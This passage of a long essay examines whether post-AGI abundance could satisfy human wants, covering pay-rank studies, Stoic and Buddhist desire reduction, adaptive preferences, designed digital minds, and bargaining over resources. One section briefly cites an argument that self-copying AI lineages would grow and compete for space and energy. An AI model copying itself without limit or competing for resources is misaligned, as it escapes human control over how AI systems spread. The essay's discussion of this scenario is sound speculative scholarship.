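Card and colleagues also sent some employees a placebo email, which used similar wording but linked to the pay of top administrators. It had no such effect on low-paid staff, so the words "pay inequality" in the original email probably didn't cause the effect. When the researchers tested pay rank and the size of the pay gap together, only rank still predicted how low-paid people reacted.

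This is the most convincing evidence that comparisons can make people less satisfied, but it doesn't show how much they matter to a whole life. One of the three questions in the index asked whether the respondent's pay was fair compared with others in the department, and someone who had just learned she was the worst paid would almost certainly change her answer. Only about a fifth of employees responded. The survey also began within ten days of the email, so the feeling may have faded later. When the researchers checked online directories two to three years later, the lowest-paid quarter of those who got the email were about two percentage points more likely to have left, but this could be chance.

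If being paid less than the median makes people less satisfied, and being paid more doesn't make them more satisfied, then differences in pay rank do net harm, even though average rank never changes. A society in which everyone had the same income would avoid that harm. The pattern isn't certain, however, because when Card and colleagues compared professors with the rest of their campus instead of their department, the well-paid ones did become more satisfied after the email.

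### Norway's tax records

In 2001 it became easy for Norwegians to look up each other's incomes online. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer people grew by 29% after the change, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

These figures give a rough lower limit on how much of the gap comes from comparison. If the happiness gap was 100 before the change, it was 129 afterwards, so about 22% of the new gap came from the extra openness. For life satisfaction, the figure is about 17%. The full share is probably higher, because Norwegians had surely compared themselves with others before 2001, at least by looking at houses and cars.

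Some of this effect may come from how people are treated rather than from pride and envy. Once incomes are public, acquaintances, employers and possible partners can find out who is rich, and may treat rich people better. The website could therefore have made rich people happier even if they never looked anyone up.

### Is it all rank?

Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore made the most extreme claim in this literature in 2010. They used a large survey of British adults to test whether life satisfaction depends on income itself, on how far income is above or below a group's average, or on income rank within the group. Rank predicted life satisfaction, and once they accounted for it, neither of the others did. If this is right, the relative share is 1, and a raise for everyone that leaves the order unchanged makes nobody more satisfied.

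Within any one group, a higher income always means a higher rank. To separate the effects of income and rank, researchers have to compare people who have the same income but rank differently because they belong to different groups, such as regions or age groups. A nurse with a given salary ranks higher in a poor region than in London, but she also pays less rent there. Some of the apparent effect of rank may therefore be an effect of prices.

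Rank also explains satisfaction poorly at the top of the income scale. Someone with an income of $100,000 a year is above more than half of American households, so getting richer can move them up by less than half of the national ranking. Yet in Killingsworth's comparison, the gap in satisfaction between people at about that income and the very rich was nearly three times the gap between people at that income and those on $15,000 to $30,000, though his samples of the rich were unusual. Millionaires may compare themselves only with other millionaires, but that would make their high satisfaction hard to explain, since half of them must rank in the lower half of that group.

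Comparisons between countries are stronger evidence against the importance of rank. Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction rises about as steeply with income between countries as within them. If only rank within a country mattered, people in rich countries would be no more satisfied on average than people in poor ones, because the average rank is the same in every country. In the model, the finding implies a relative share near zero.

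Luttmer's result and this one can't both be correct measures of the same thing. The comparison between countries probably understates the relative share, because rich countries also tend to have better hospitals and more honest officials, which benefit people whatever their own income. Luttmer's result probably overstates it, because neighbours' earnings also affect prices. A share between a fifth and a half would fit the imagined choices and the Norwegian records, and seems the best guess for rich countries, but nobody has measured it well enough to rule out figures outside that range.

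### Rank among the rich

If people's appetite for goods levels off before their appetite for rank does, rank should make up a larger share of what they want as they get richer. There is little evidence of this so far. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, income did not significantly affect how often people made positional choices. In Card's study, the lowest paid cared most about rank, though they were low paid only compared with their colleagues.

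Differences between countries fit the idea somewhat better. Studies in rich Western countries usually find that people are less satisfied when others earn more, while results from poorer countries and former communist ones are mixed. In Russia, the economist Claudia Senik found that people were more satisfied when others like them earned more. The Russian result may have little to do with wealth, because in a fast-changing economy a colleague's success can be a sign that one's own income will rise too. None of these studies covers many people who already have all the goods they could use, the group that matters most for predictions about abundance.

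### An end or a means

As Frank's example of schools showed, people often want rank for what it brings. If that were their only reason, abundance could weaken the desire by supplying some of those things in other ways.

In their 2015 review, the psychologists Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland set four conditions for calling the desire for status a fundamental motive. Status has to affect people's long-term well-being and health, drive a wide range of behaviour, matter in its own right, and do all this across cultures, ages and personalities. They concluded that the desire for status meets all four conditions.

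The three psychologists, though, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference of other people, which is not the same as a high income. A midwife can have plenty of it on an ordinary salary. We also can't tell from their conclusion how much people would still want status if it brought no other benefits.

Card's experiment separates the two motives fairly well. The email told employees where to look up their colleagues' pay, and the survey followed within ten days, which left little time for anyone to start treating them differently. The separation isn't perfect, because half to three quarters of employees in the selected departments got the same email and could look up each other's pay. Card and colleagues also point out that low-paid workers could have taken their colleagues' salaries as good news about what they might earn themselves. If they had cared only about their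 own prospects, they should have become more satisfied, but they became less satisfied. Still, a worker who learns that she is underpaid may be upset because she thinks her boss has cheated her, rather than because she wants to outrank anyone.

### An experiment with whole towns

To measure the relative share directly, researchers could give people a permanent extra income in many similar towns. In some towns every resident would get it, and in others only one in ten, chosen at random. The researchers would then compare how much recipients benefited in the two groups of towns, after adjusting for any rise in local rents. The relative share would be zero if recipients benefited just as much when all their neighbours got the money too, and a half if they benefited only half as much.

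Secrecy would help separate the desire for rank itself from the desire for the better treatment it brings. In some of the towns with few recipients, only the recipients would know who had the money. As long as they didn't spend it too visibly, their neighbours would have no reason to treat them better, so any extra satisfaction they got from being ahead would come from rank itself. Researchers could also vary the payment from a few thousand dollars a year to several times the local average, to see whether the share of satisfaction that comes from relative position grows with wealth.

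Such a trial would be expensive, though a government that already planned to test a universal income could include much of it in that test. The trial would also tend to understate the importance of rank, because people in a town where everyone had become rich could still compare themselves with the next town.

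## Whether changing people's desires would count as satisfying them

A man who wants a car can get one or stop wanting one. Either way, he no longer has an unmet want. Abundance seems least able to supply high rank, so losing the desire might help most when people want rank. But philosophers have long recommended this method for every kind of want.

### What Stoics and Buddhists hoped to gain

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that people become free by removing their desires rather than by satisfying them. Anyone who wants something that others control can be threatened with losing it, so he has a master even if he is a consul. Epictetus thought this applied to wanting leisure or books as much as to wanting money. He told his students to practise detachment on a pot or a cup, then on a dog or a horse, and finally on their own bodies, children and wives, though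 they still had to look after their families. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Ethics* describes the ideal Stoic life, which the Stoics thought hardly anyone achieved, as free of disturbing passions but with appropriate emotions and every duty fulfilled.

Epictetus promises that someone who wants only what depends on his own will can never be disappointed. This requires him not to count even the loss of a child as a harm to himself, and many parents would refuse to do that.

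In his first sermon, the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta* (Access to Insight), the Buddha says that suffering comes from craving and that giving up craving ends it. He also rejects self-mortification, so deprivation isn't the aim. Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, explains that an awakened person still enjoys the taste of an apple without craving it.

Buddhists also don't try to get rid of every desire. In *Buddhist Economics*, the Thai monk Payutto distinguishes *taṇhā*, the craving for pleasure and for things that feed the sense of self, from *chanda*, the desire for true well-being. He thinks only craving is unlimited. A hungry man's desire for nourishment ends when he has eaten enough, but his craving for delicious flavours may not. Koh's *Canonical Logic of Prosperity* (2026) likewise describes early Buddhism as refining craving into aspiration.

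Harris finds two Buddhist complaints about ordinary pleasure, and abundance would answer only one of them. The first is that pleasant things are hard to get and keep. Bhaddiya, a king who became a monk, said that he had lived in fear for his wealth despite his guards. Harris remarks that he might have slept soundly with "invincible magical golems", and robots might protect him equally well. The second complaint is that craving grows when people indulge it, as a leper's sores get worse when he scratches them. Payutto retells the legend of King Mandhātu, who ruled the earth for 84,000 years, got bored, and was given half of a heaven. He then wanted the other half, and died unsatisfied. If most people are like Mandhātu, abundance will make them worse off. But his story is a legend, and most people in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery study asked for much less than he did.

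One old objection is that nobody can use desire to get rid of desire, because the wish to be free of it would remain. In Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15*, the Buddha's disciple Ānanda answers by asking a critic whether his desire to walk to the park faded once he got there. The wish to stop craving can likewise end once it is fulfilled.

### The fox and the widows

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The political theorist Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fox to criticise utilitarians who judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him does him no harm by this standard. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so Elster asked in the title chapter why the fox's present wants should settle who gets the grapes. He used the term adaptive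 preferences for desires that have shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get.

In his preface to the book, Richard Holton draws out two objections. If people's desires adapt completely, any policy will satisfy them, so a utilitarian has no way to choose between policies. And it seems plain that the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

The economist Amartya Sen illustrated the problem with a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only about one in forty widows. Yet the widows were generally worse fed and got less medical care. The survey asked about health rather than wants, and some widows may have thought it improper to complain. Still, few people would conclude from their answers that the widows needed less food or medicine than the widowers. The philosopher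 Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village that had no reliable supply of clean water. They felt no anger about their conditions until they learned from a government programme that they were entitled to better.

### Telling wisdom from resignation

A Stoic who is content with little and a widow who expects little might give the same answers in a survey. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell them apart.

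One is autonomy, or whether the person's desires are really her own. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately plan their characters, as Stoics and Buddhists do. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that they differ but thinks Elster never says exactly how. The difference can't be that character planning is conscious, because people don't consciously decide to be hungry or sleepy, and nothing is wrong with those desires.

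Colburn's own answer is covert influence. An explanation of a desire is covert if it would stop being the true explanation once the person knew about it. The fox can't keep believing the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because he can't reach them. A Buddhist monk, by contrast, can keep giving up his desires while knowing exactly why he is doing it.

This seems right about the fox, but it doesn't cover everyone who has given up. A beggar may say he stopped wanting a house because he knew he would never have one. He isn't hiding anything from himself, yet he would surely be better off with a house. Colburn allows that something may still be wrong with the situation of a very hungry woman who deliberately learns to like cheap food. Even if a desire is autonomous, in the sense of being someone's own, satisfying it may not be enough for her.

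Some desire theorists already use a second test, which is whether a person would have the desire if fully informed. This helps with the village women, who may never have known what it is like to be well fed. But Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a problem raised by James Griffin, who would like caviar if he had educated his palate. He hasn't, so giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him. We could ask instead what a fully informed Griffin would want for his ignorant self, but the informed Griffin might despise the ignorant one and wish him ill. If we require the informed Griffin to be benevolent, the test becomes circular, because it defines what is good for Griffin as whatever someone who wants what is good for Griffin would want.

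A third test is whether people endorse their desires on reflection. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. On reflection she would side with obedience, which her circumstances may have taught her to want.

A simpler test is to offer people the thing they say they don't want. Bhaddiya gave up wealth he already had, so nobody can accuse him of sour grapes. The fox in the fable would probably eat the grapes if somebody lowered the branch. Abundance would make this test easy to run for any want that machines can supply, and we would have good reason to believe people who still chose a modest life. But the test can fail in both directions. Someone who has spent forty years in prison may refuse to leave, and a man who has lost his legs may be wise to stop longing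 to run even though he would take new legs at once.

### A mind that wants a button pressed

Hardship can shrink desires, but an engineer could also design a mind to want very little. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind whose only desire is for a particular red button to be pressed at least once. A single press would satisfy that desire permanently.

On a desire theory of well-being, how good this is for the mind depends on how we count desires. Heathwood says that, in the theory's simplest form, frustrated desires count against a life and stronger desires matter more. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong wants, three unmet. The table compares meeting those three with deleting them. It also includes the button mind, whose one want we assume is equally strong.

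| Way of counting | Seven met, three unmet | Meet the other three | Delete the other three | Button mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met minus unmet | 4 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Only unmet wants count, as losses | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of wants met | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the last two methods, the fox is as well off despising the grapes as eating them, and the button mind has the best possible life. On the first method, removing an unmet desire does only half as much good as satisfying it, and the button mind's life contains very little good. The first method's results fit most people's judgement better.

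But the first method rewards adding wants, as with Parfit's drug. Another of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If the woman installed a million wants like that, she would gain a million units. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the usual definition, on which a preference is satisfied whenever what the person prefers is the case, so she wouldn't have to know about the stars.

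Philosophers therefore restrict which desires count, but none of the usual restrictions clearly excludes the button:

- **The desire must be for the thing itself.** The mind wants the button pressed for its own sake.
- **The desire must survive full information.** There may be no fact about the button that would change the mind's preference.
- **The person must endorse the desire.** An engineer can add a second desire, to have the first.
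- **The desire must come with feeling.** An engineer might be able to add eagerness beforehand and joy afterwards.
- **The desire must be reasonable.** This does exclude the button if pressing it is pointless, but it also excludes Rawls's grass-counter, and it needs a standard of what is worth wanting that doesn't come from anyone's desires.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction counts, a machine that merely acts to get the button pressed gains nothing from the press, but a mind that really longs for it still could. Shulman and Bostrom write that a designer could avoid pointless desires by building minds that want love, knowledge and achievement and giving them close equivalents in virtual reality.

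A desire theorist can reasonably accept that the press is good for the mind that longs for it. It is hard to see how giving such a mind friends it doesn't care about would benefit it. She can add that a mind with richer desires, all of them satisfied, would have a much better life. But she then needs a way to compare how strong different minds' desires are, and their choices alone can't provide one.

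### Editing one's own desires

According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* distinguishes mere abundance from a "plastic" utopia, where people can change their bodies, emotions and desires with a thought or a pill.

Suppose a father's son is ill, and one pill would cure the boy while another would stop the father from caring. The second pill would remove the father's desire but give him nothing he wants, because he wants his son to be well, not to feel content. But a smoker who would rather not crave cigarettes does get what he wants from a pill that ends the craving. So removing a desire satisfies a person only if he already wanted to be rid of it. Asking him afterwards can't show whether he did, because the change that removed the desire could also have made him glad it was gone.

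Unlike the father, who can refuse the pill, a child whose parents choose his desires before birth has no chance to refuse. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". Nobody in such a society would complain, so nobody would have a reason to look for the mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that circumstances can be mediocre even if everyone in them is content. Someone who counts only unmet wants would deny that, but someone who subtracts unmet wants from met ones can agree, because the children could have had more wants that were also met.

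Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that a plastic utopia would last. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that Bostrom underestimates positional goods and control over other people, which nobody can get simply by wishing. He also expects evolution to continue, because it requires only heritable traits that affect how fast things reproduce. Once an AI system can copy itself and keep its descendants much like itself, its lineage can grow exponentially, and lineages will compete. Even beings with no interest in reproducing will then have to compete for finite space and energy, so they may not be able to use resources as they wish.

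The same argument applies to contentment. Suppose one mind in a million wants to copy itself and does so every ten years, while the rest are happy as they are. After 200 years, the copiers outnumber the others. People who had edited themselves to want little might then lose even that, although the mind whose button has already been pressed would have nothing to fear.

Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that the competition will be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He concedes that some futures might avoid competition, but guesses that they would be unstable. That guess is the weakest step in his argument, because a government with the powers of a plastic utopia might be able to stop anyone from copying themselves without limit.

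### Giving up the desire for rank

The desire for high rank is a better candidate for editing than the desire for grapes, because nobody can supply high rank to everyone. Suppose ten people each want to be first, and count +1 for each satisfied desire and −1 for each unsatisfied one. One person gets what they want and nine do not, so the total is −8. If all ten lose the desire, the total is 0.

The earlier model of overwork, in which everyone works 60 hours a week for a utility of 2.59, gives a stronger argument. Suppose one woman deletes her concern for rank and cuts her hours to 40. Her utility is 2.69 by her new desires, but it would be 2.49 by her old ones because she has fallen behind. We can't say whether she is better off without deciding which desires to use. But if everyone makes the same edit, they all work 40 hours, nobody falls behind, and everyone's utility is 2.69 by both the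 old desires and the new. Unlike the fox, which never agreed to have its desires changed, they could all agree to the edit beforehand.

This assumes that everyone starts out equal. A man who consumes twice the average would lose the satisfaction of being ahead, and while he still had his old desires he might never agree to the change. A chess player who lost the wish to win might also lose most of her interest in chess. Payutto would probably see little loss in this, since he thinks status symbols get their artificial value from craving and conceit. But Shulman and Bostrom also worry that rewriting human psychology could destroy things we value about being human, and the wish to excel may be one of them.

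The greater danger is removing too much. Dislike of being at the bottom is sometimes anger at unfair treatment. Nussbaum's villagers needed their anger to ask for clean water, and an edit that removed the pain of low rank might remove that anger too. People at the top would then have a reason to recommend the edit to everyone below them and avoid it themselves.

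## Whether limited wants would make abundance easy to share

Several writers on AI hope that machines could meet most human desires at trivial cost, and that people would then have little to fight over. If machines could do this, nobody would need to change what people want.

### A small share of a very large stock

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes resource-satiable values, which a small share of a very large stock of resources would almost fully meet. Such values don't have to be satiable in the strict sense, where more resources eventually add nothing. For example, someone whose utility from x units is x/(1+x) gets 99.9% of the way to her upper limit with 1,000 units, which is a thousandth of a stock of a million. If her utility were linear in resources, a thousandth of the stock would give her only a thousandth of the utility of the whole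 stock, however large it was.

One of their examples is a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, along with futuristic health care and entertainment. For this to cost only 5% of world output, output would have to be 50 to 75 times what it was in 2017, which is about six doublings. That would take about two hundred years at the pace of the past century, or 23 years at Amodei's upper figure of 20% growth a year.

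If a state became so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life, whether it gave 0.1% or nothing would matter far more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for very small quantities. It could cover moral causes too. A government that cares mainly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals may allow factory farms while the country is poor. But if it cares about animals at all, it will discourage factory farms once the country is rich enough.

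The argument covers only values that compete with others for resources and that nobody opposes directly. Paying for medicine in poor countries fits this description, but a ban on hunting doesn't.

Weak generosity can also fail to fund a cause even when many people share it. Suppose each of a thousand people values a unit of her own consumption at 1, and a unit that anyone spends on ending poverty at 0.01. Acting alone, she keeps her money. But if all thousand give one unit to end poverty, each loses 1 and gains 10. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that people could gain a lot by agreeing to fund such causes together.

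### Drexler's two parties

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that abundance would give even selfish rivals a reason to share. He developed the argument in a 2024 essay with the same title. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. A "Paretotopian" outcome is one that leaves almost everyone better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

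Two parties, such as people, companies or countries, each hold half of 1 unit of resources, and the total is about to grow. They can split the larger total equally, or one of them can try to grab 90% of it. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility and compares 50% growth with thousandfold growth. He doesn't estimate the odds that the grab succeeds, so suppose a party that tries it gets 90% of the larger total with some probability and otherwise keeps its original 0.5.

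If the new total is T, peace multiplies a party's holdings by T and adds ln T to its utility. A win multiplies its holdings by 1.8T and adds ln(1.8T). Fighting therefore has higher expected utility than peace only if the chance of winning is above ln T / ln(1.8T). The table gives this threshold and those for the other two curves.

| Utility | Total grows by 50% | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
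| x | 29% | 56% |
| ln x | 41% | 92% |
| x/(1+x) | 39% | 99.9% |

So a party with logarithmic utility and even odds should fight if the total is about to grow by 50%, but should choose peace if it is about to grow a thousandfold. These figures leave out the destruction war causes. Drexler expects that a fight over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd once people understood this.

### What the logarithm leaves out

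With logarithmic utility, holding 90% of the total instead of half adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, to utility, whether the total is one unit or a billion. Growth deters fighting in this example only because the loser gets none of it. If the loser still got the other 10% of the larger total, fighting would have higher expected utility than an even split whenever the chance of winning exceeded about 73%, however much the total grew.

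On the bounded curve, the gain from taking a larger share shrinks with growth. Holding 90% instead of half is worth 0.15 after 50% growth, but less than 0.001 after thousandfold growth. Even a party certain to win would then gain so little that almost any loss from fighting would deter it. Drexler's conclusion therefore holds only if the value curve flattens faster than a logarithm.

Drexler concedes this in a footnote to his essay. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from $100,000 a year to $200,000 counts the same as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He thinks most people on $100,000 would care far more about the first, and concludes that how much people value an outcome depends on their circumstances when they consider it. His argument therefore requires people to make a single decision before the growth happens.

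He may be right about how people feel, but a peace that depends on those feelings is fragile. Someone earning $100,000 may see little difference between $100 million and $200 million only because both are so far beyond what she has. Once she has the first $100 million, she may care a great deal about the second, so the original bargain would have to bind people who no longer liked it.

The growth may also come gradually. A thousandfold increase is about seventeen rounds of 50% growth, and at 20% a year each round takes a little over two years. If the parties reconsider whether to fight at every round, the threshold for fighting is 41% each time.

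### People who want all they can get

One person with unlimited wants wouldn't necessarily cause conflict. Suppose ten people share a million units. Nine of them need 1,000 each, and the tenth has linear utility. She can have 991,000 units, more than 99% of the total, while the others have all they need. She then has little reason to attack nine people for the remaining less than 1%.

With three such people, the other seven need 7,000 units and the three can have 331,000 each. If one of the three seized the other two's shares, she would triple her holdings. Even if she would lose everything in defeat, she would gain on average by fighting if her chance of winning were above one in three. This would still be true if they were sharing a trillion units. The seven modest people could easily get hurt in the fight. Most people who chose the largest prize in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey may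 not have unlimited wants, but in a world of eight billion people, a tiny fraction who do would be enough to cause trouble.

Getting rich could also make more people insatiable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers people whose selfish wants flatten but whose other wants don't. Say a woman's utility is 100 ln x + y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on strangers. Her hundredth unit of selfish spending adds about 1 to her utility, the same as a unit spent on strangers, so she keeps the first 100 units and gives away the rest. With 50 units she gives nothing, and with a million she gives 99.99%.

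That is good news if her open-ended want is to help strangers. But someone else might want twice as many blissful copies of himself, or want to collect galaxies or fill them with shrines to himself. MacAskill and Moorhouse find little sign that great wealth makes people generous today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. Their giving looks more generous when compared with what they actually spend. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* puts it at perhaps 20 to 50% of their spending, since they reinvest most of their income.

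Positional goods make fighting more attractive even to people whose material wants are modest. Suppose that Drexler's two parties, with the bounded curve and thousandfold growth, each gain an extra 0.1 in utility for finishing ahead of the other, or 0.05 for finishing level. Being ahead is worth only a tenth as much as all the goods a party could ever have, yet the minimum chance of winning that justifies a fight falls from 99.9% to 93%.

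Drexler suggests that growth could make everyone richer without changing anyone's rank. For example, billionaires would build starships while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but it wouldn't help people who want a higher one. He also admits that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

Bostrom and colleagues are more hopeful about power. They say most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is surely true, but the gamble risks a person's own freedom, so someone could turn it down and still want to rule ten other people once her own freedom was safe.

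### Trading near for far

Altruists with linear values also want as many resources as possible, but they may not care where those resources are. Most people would presumably be happy with a common-sense utopia in our own galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that the majority could take the Milky Way and total utilitarians could take every other galaxy within reach. The majority would get nearly everything it wanted, and the utilitarians would give up only about one part in 20 billion of the resources within reach.

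*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example. One group values all the resources near Earth at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the other group values them the other way round. If each group holds half of everything, each has a utility of 50.5. If they trade so that each holds all the resources it prefers, each has a utility of 100. This is also the result under Nash bargaining, a standard rule from game theory that picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains.

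Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar deal between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources. If the digital minds took 99.99% and humans 0.01%, a total utilitarian would consider the result 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves. On the bounded curve, reaching 90% takes nine units, so the whole stock would have to be at least 90,000 units for the humans' 0.01% to be enough. Shulman and Bostrom worry more about keeping the deal than about making it, since the digital minds could soon outnumber the humans. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it.

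The mathematician Olle Häggström objected to an earlier version of this compromise. In the book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had imagined machines that turn nearly the whole accessible universe into pure pleasure but leave the Milky Way to humans and animals. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Häggström replies that such a preserve might hold 10^24 thriving beings where 10^45 even happier ones could have lived. Having billions of other galaxies full of pleasure doesn't make that loss any smaller, just as the survival of seven billion other people doesn't excuse a murder. (He adds that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.)

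Häggström is right about utilitarians who could simply take everything, but those who would have to fight for it would give up very little by accepting the deal. They should give up the Milky Way rather than accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing all the other galaxies.

### Where trade breaks down

Distance doesn't help when two groups want the same place. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. *Stratified Utopia* gives this example in the discussion below the essay, and puts the chance of a future divided between near and far at about 5%. That figure is unreliable because it multiplies four rough guesses, but it shows that even a supporter of the idea thinks such a future is unlikely.

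Two groups that both have linear values have less to offer each other. If one wants to fill galaxies with bliss and the other with wisdom, splitting the galaxies evenly gives each half of what it wants. They might do better by creating minds that are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would often work, because the most efficient way to produce one good is probably a poor way to produce another. Similar values don't always help either, since two people may agree that worship matters most but be unable to compromise on which god to worship.

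How well linear altruists do would then depend on their starting resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand were altruistic in the relevant way, these altruists would make up about 1% of people with linear wants. If everyone started equally rich and the satiable people took only a tiny share, the altruists would end up with about 1% of the universe.

Threats could do more damage than failed trades. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. Limited wants don't protect Bob, because he still has something to lose even when he has everything he wants. *Convergence and Compromise* considers a case where people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses about 2% of its value. If they count a hundred times as much,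 100 units of bad outweigh 99 units of good, and the future's value is negative overall.

### Starting with less

Drexler's two parties start out equal, unlike real people. Suppose instead that one party starts with 99% of the single unit and the other with 1%, and that peace preserves these shares while the total grows a thousandfold, giving the poorer party 10 units. If fighting would leave that party with either 900 units or its original 0.01, fighting is its better choice when its chance of winning is above 61% on the logarithmic curve, or above 91% on the bounded one. Both thresholds are lower than when the parties start out equal.

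The rich party would gain very little by taking the other's 10 units, but it might also risk very little if the poor party is too weak to hurt it. Drexler claims in his essay, without arguing for it, that good enough defences could keep a poor party safe from a rich one. If he is wrong, fear of conflict restrains only the poor party.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives a reason to expect most people to be in the weak position. Once machines can replace human labour, societies have less incentive to care about people, and those who already have power become harder to dislodge. Strikes work today because employers need workers, who will have much less bargaining power if nobody needs their labour.

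Trade can help weak parties a great deal as long as they own something. In the example from *Stratified Utopia*, if the group that prefers near resources started with 0.5% of everything instead of half, its utility before trading would be about 0.5. Under Nash bargaining, it would sell its distant resources for about a quarter of the near ones, and its utility would rise to about 25. But a group that starts with nothing cannot trade, so it has to rely on other people's generosity.

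Bostrom and colleagues therefore see an advantage in agreeing on how to share before anyone knows who will build the most advanced AI. Suppose two parties with the bounded curve each have an even chance of ending up with 1,000 units or none, which gives each an expected utility of 0.50. If both promise that the winner will give the loser 1%, or 10 units, each party's expected utility rises to 0.95.

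Once the race is over, the winner gains nothing more from the promise. A winner with the bounded curve would lose only about 0.00001 in utility by keeping it, so a trace of kindness or shame would be enough to make them keep it. A winner with linear utility would lose ten units out of a thousand, and people with such unlimited wants may try hardest to win.
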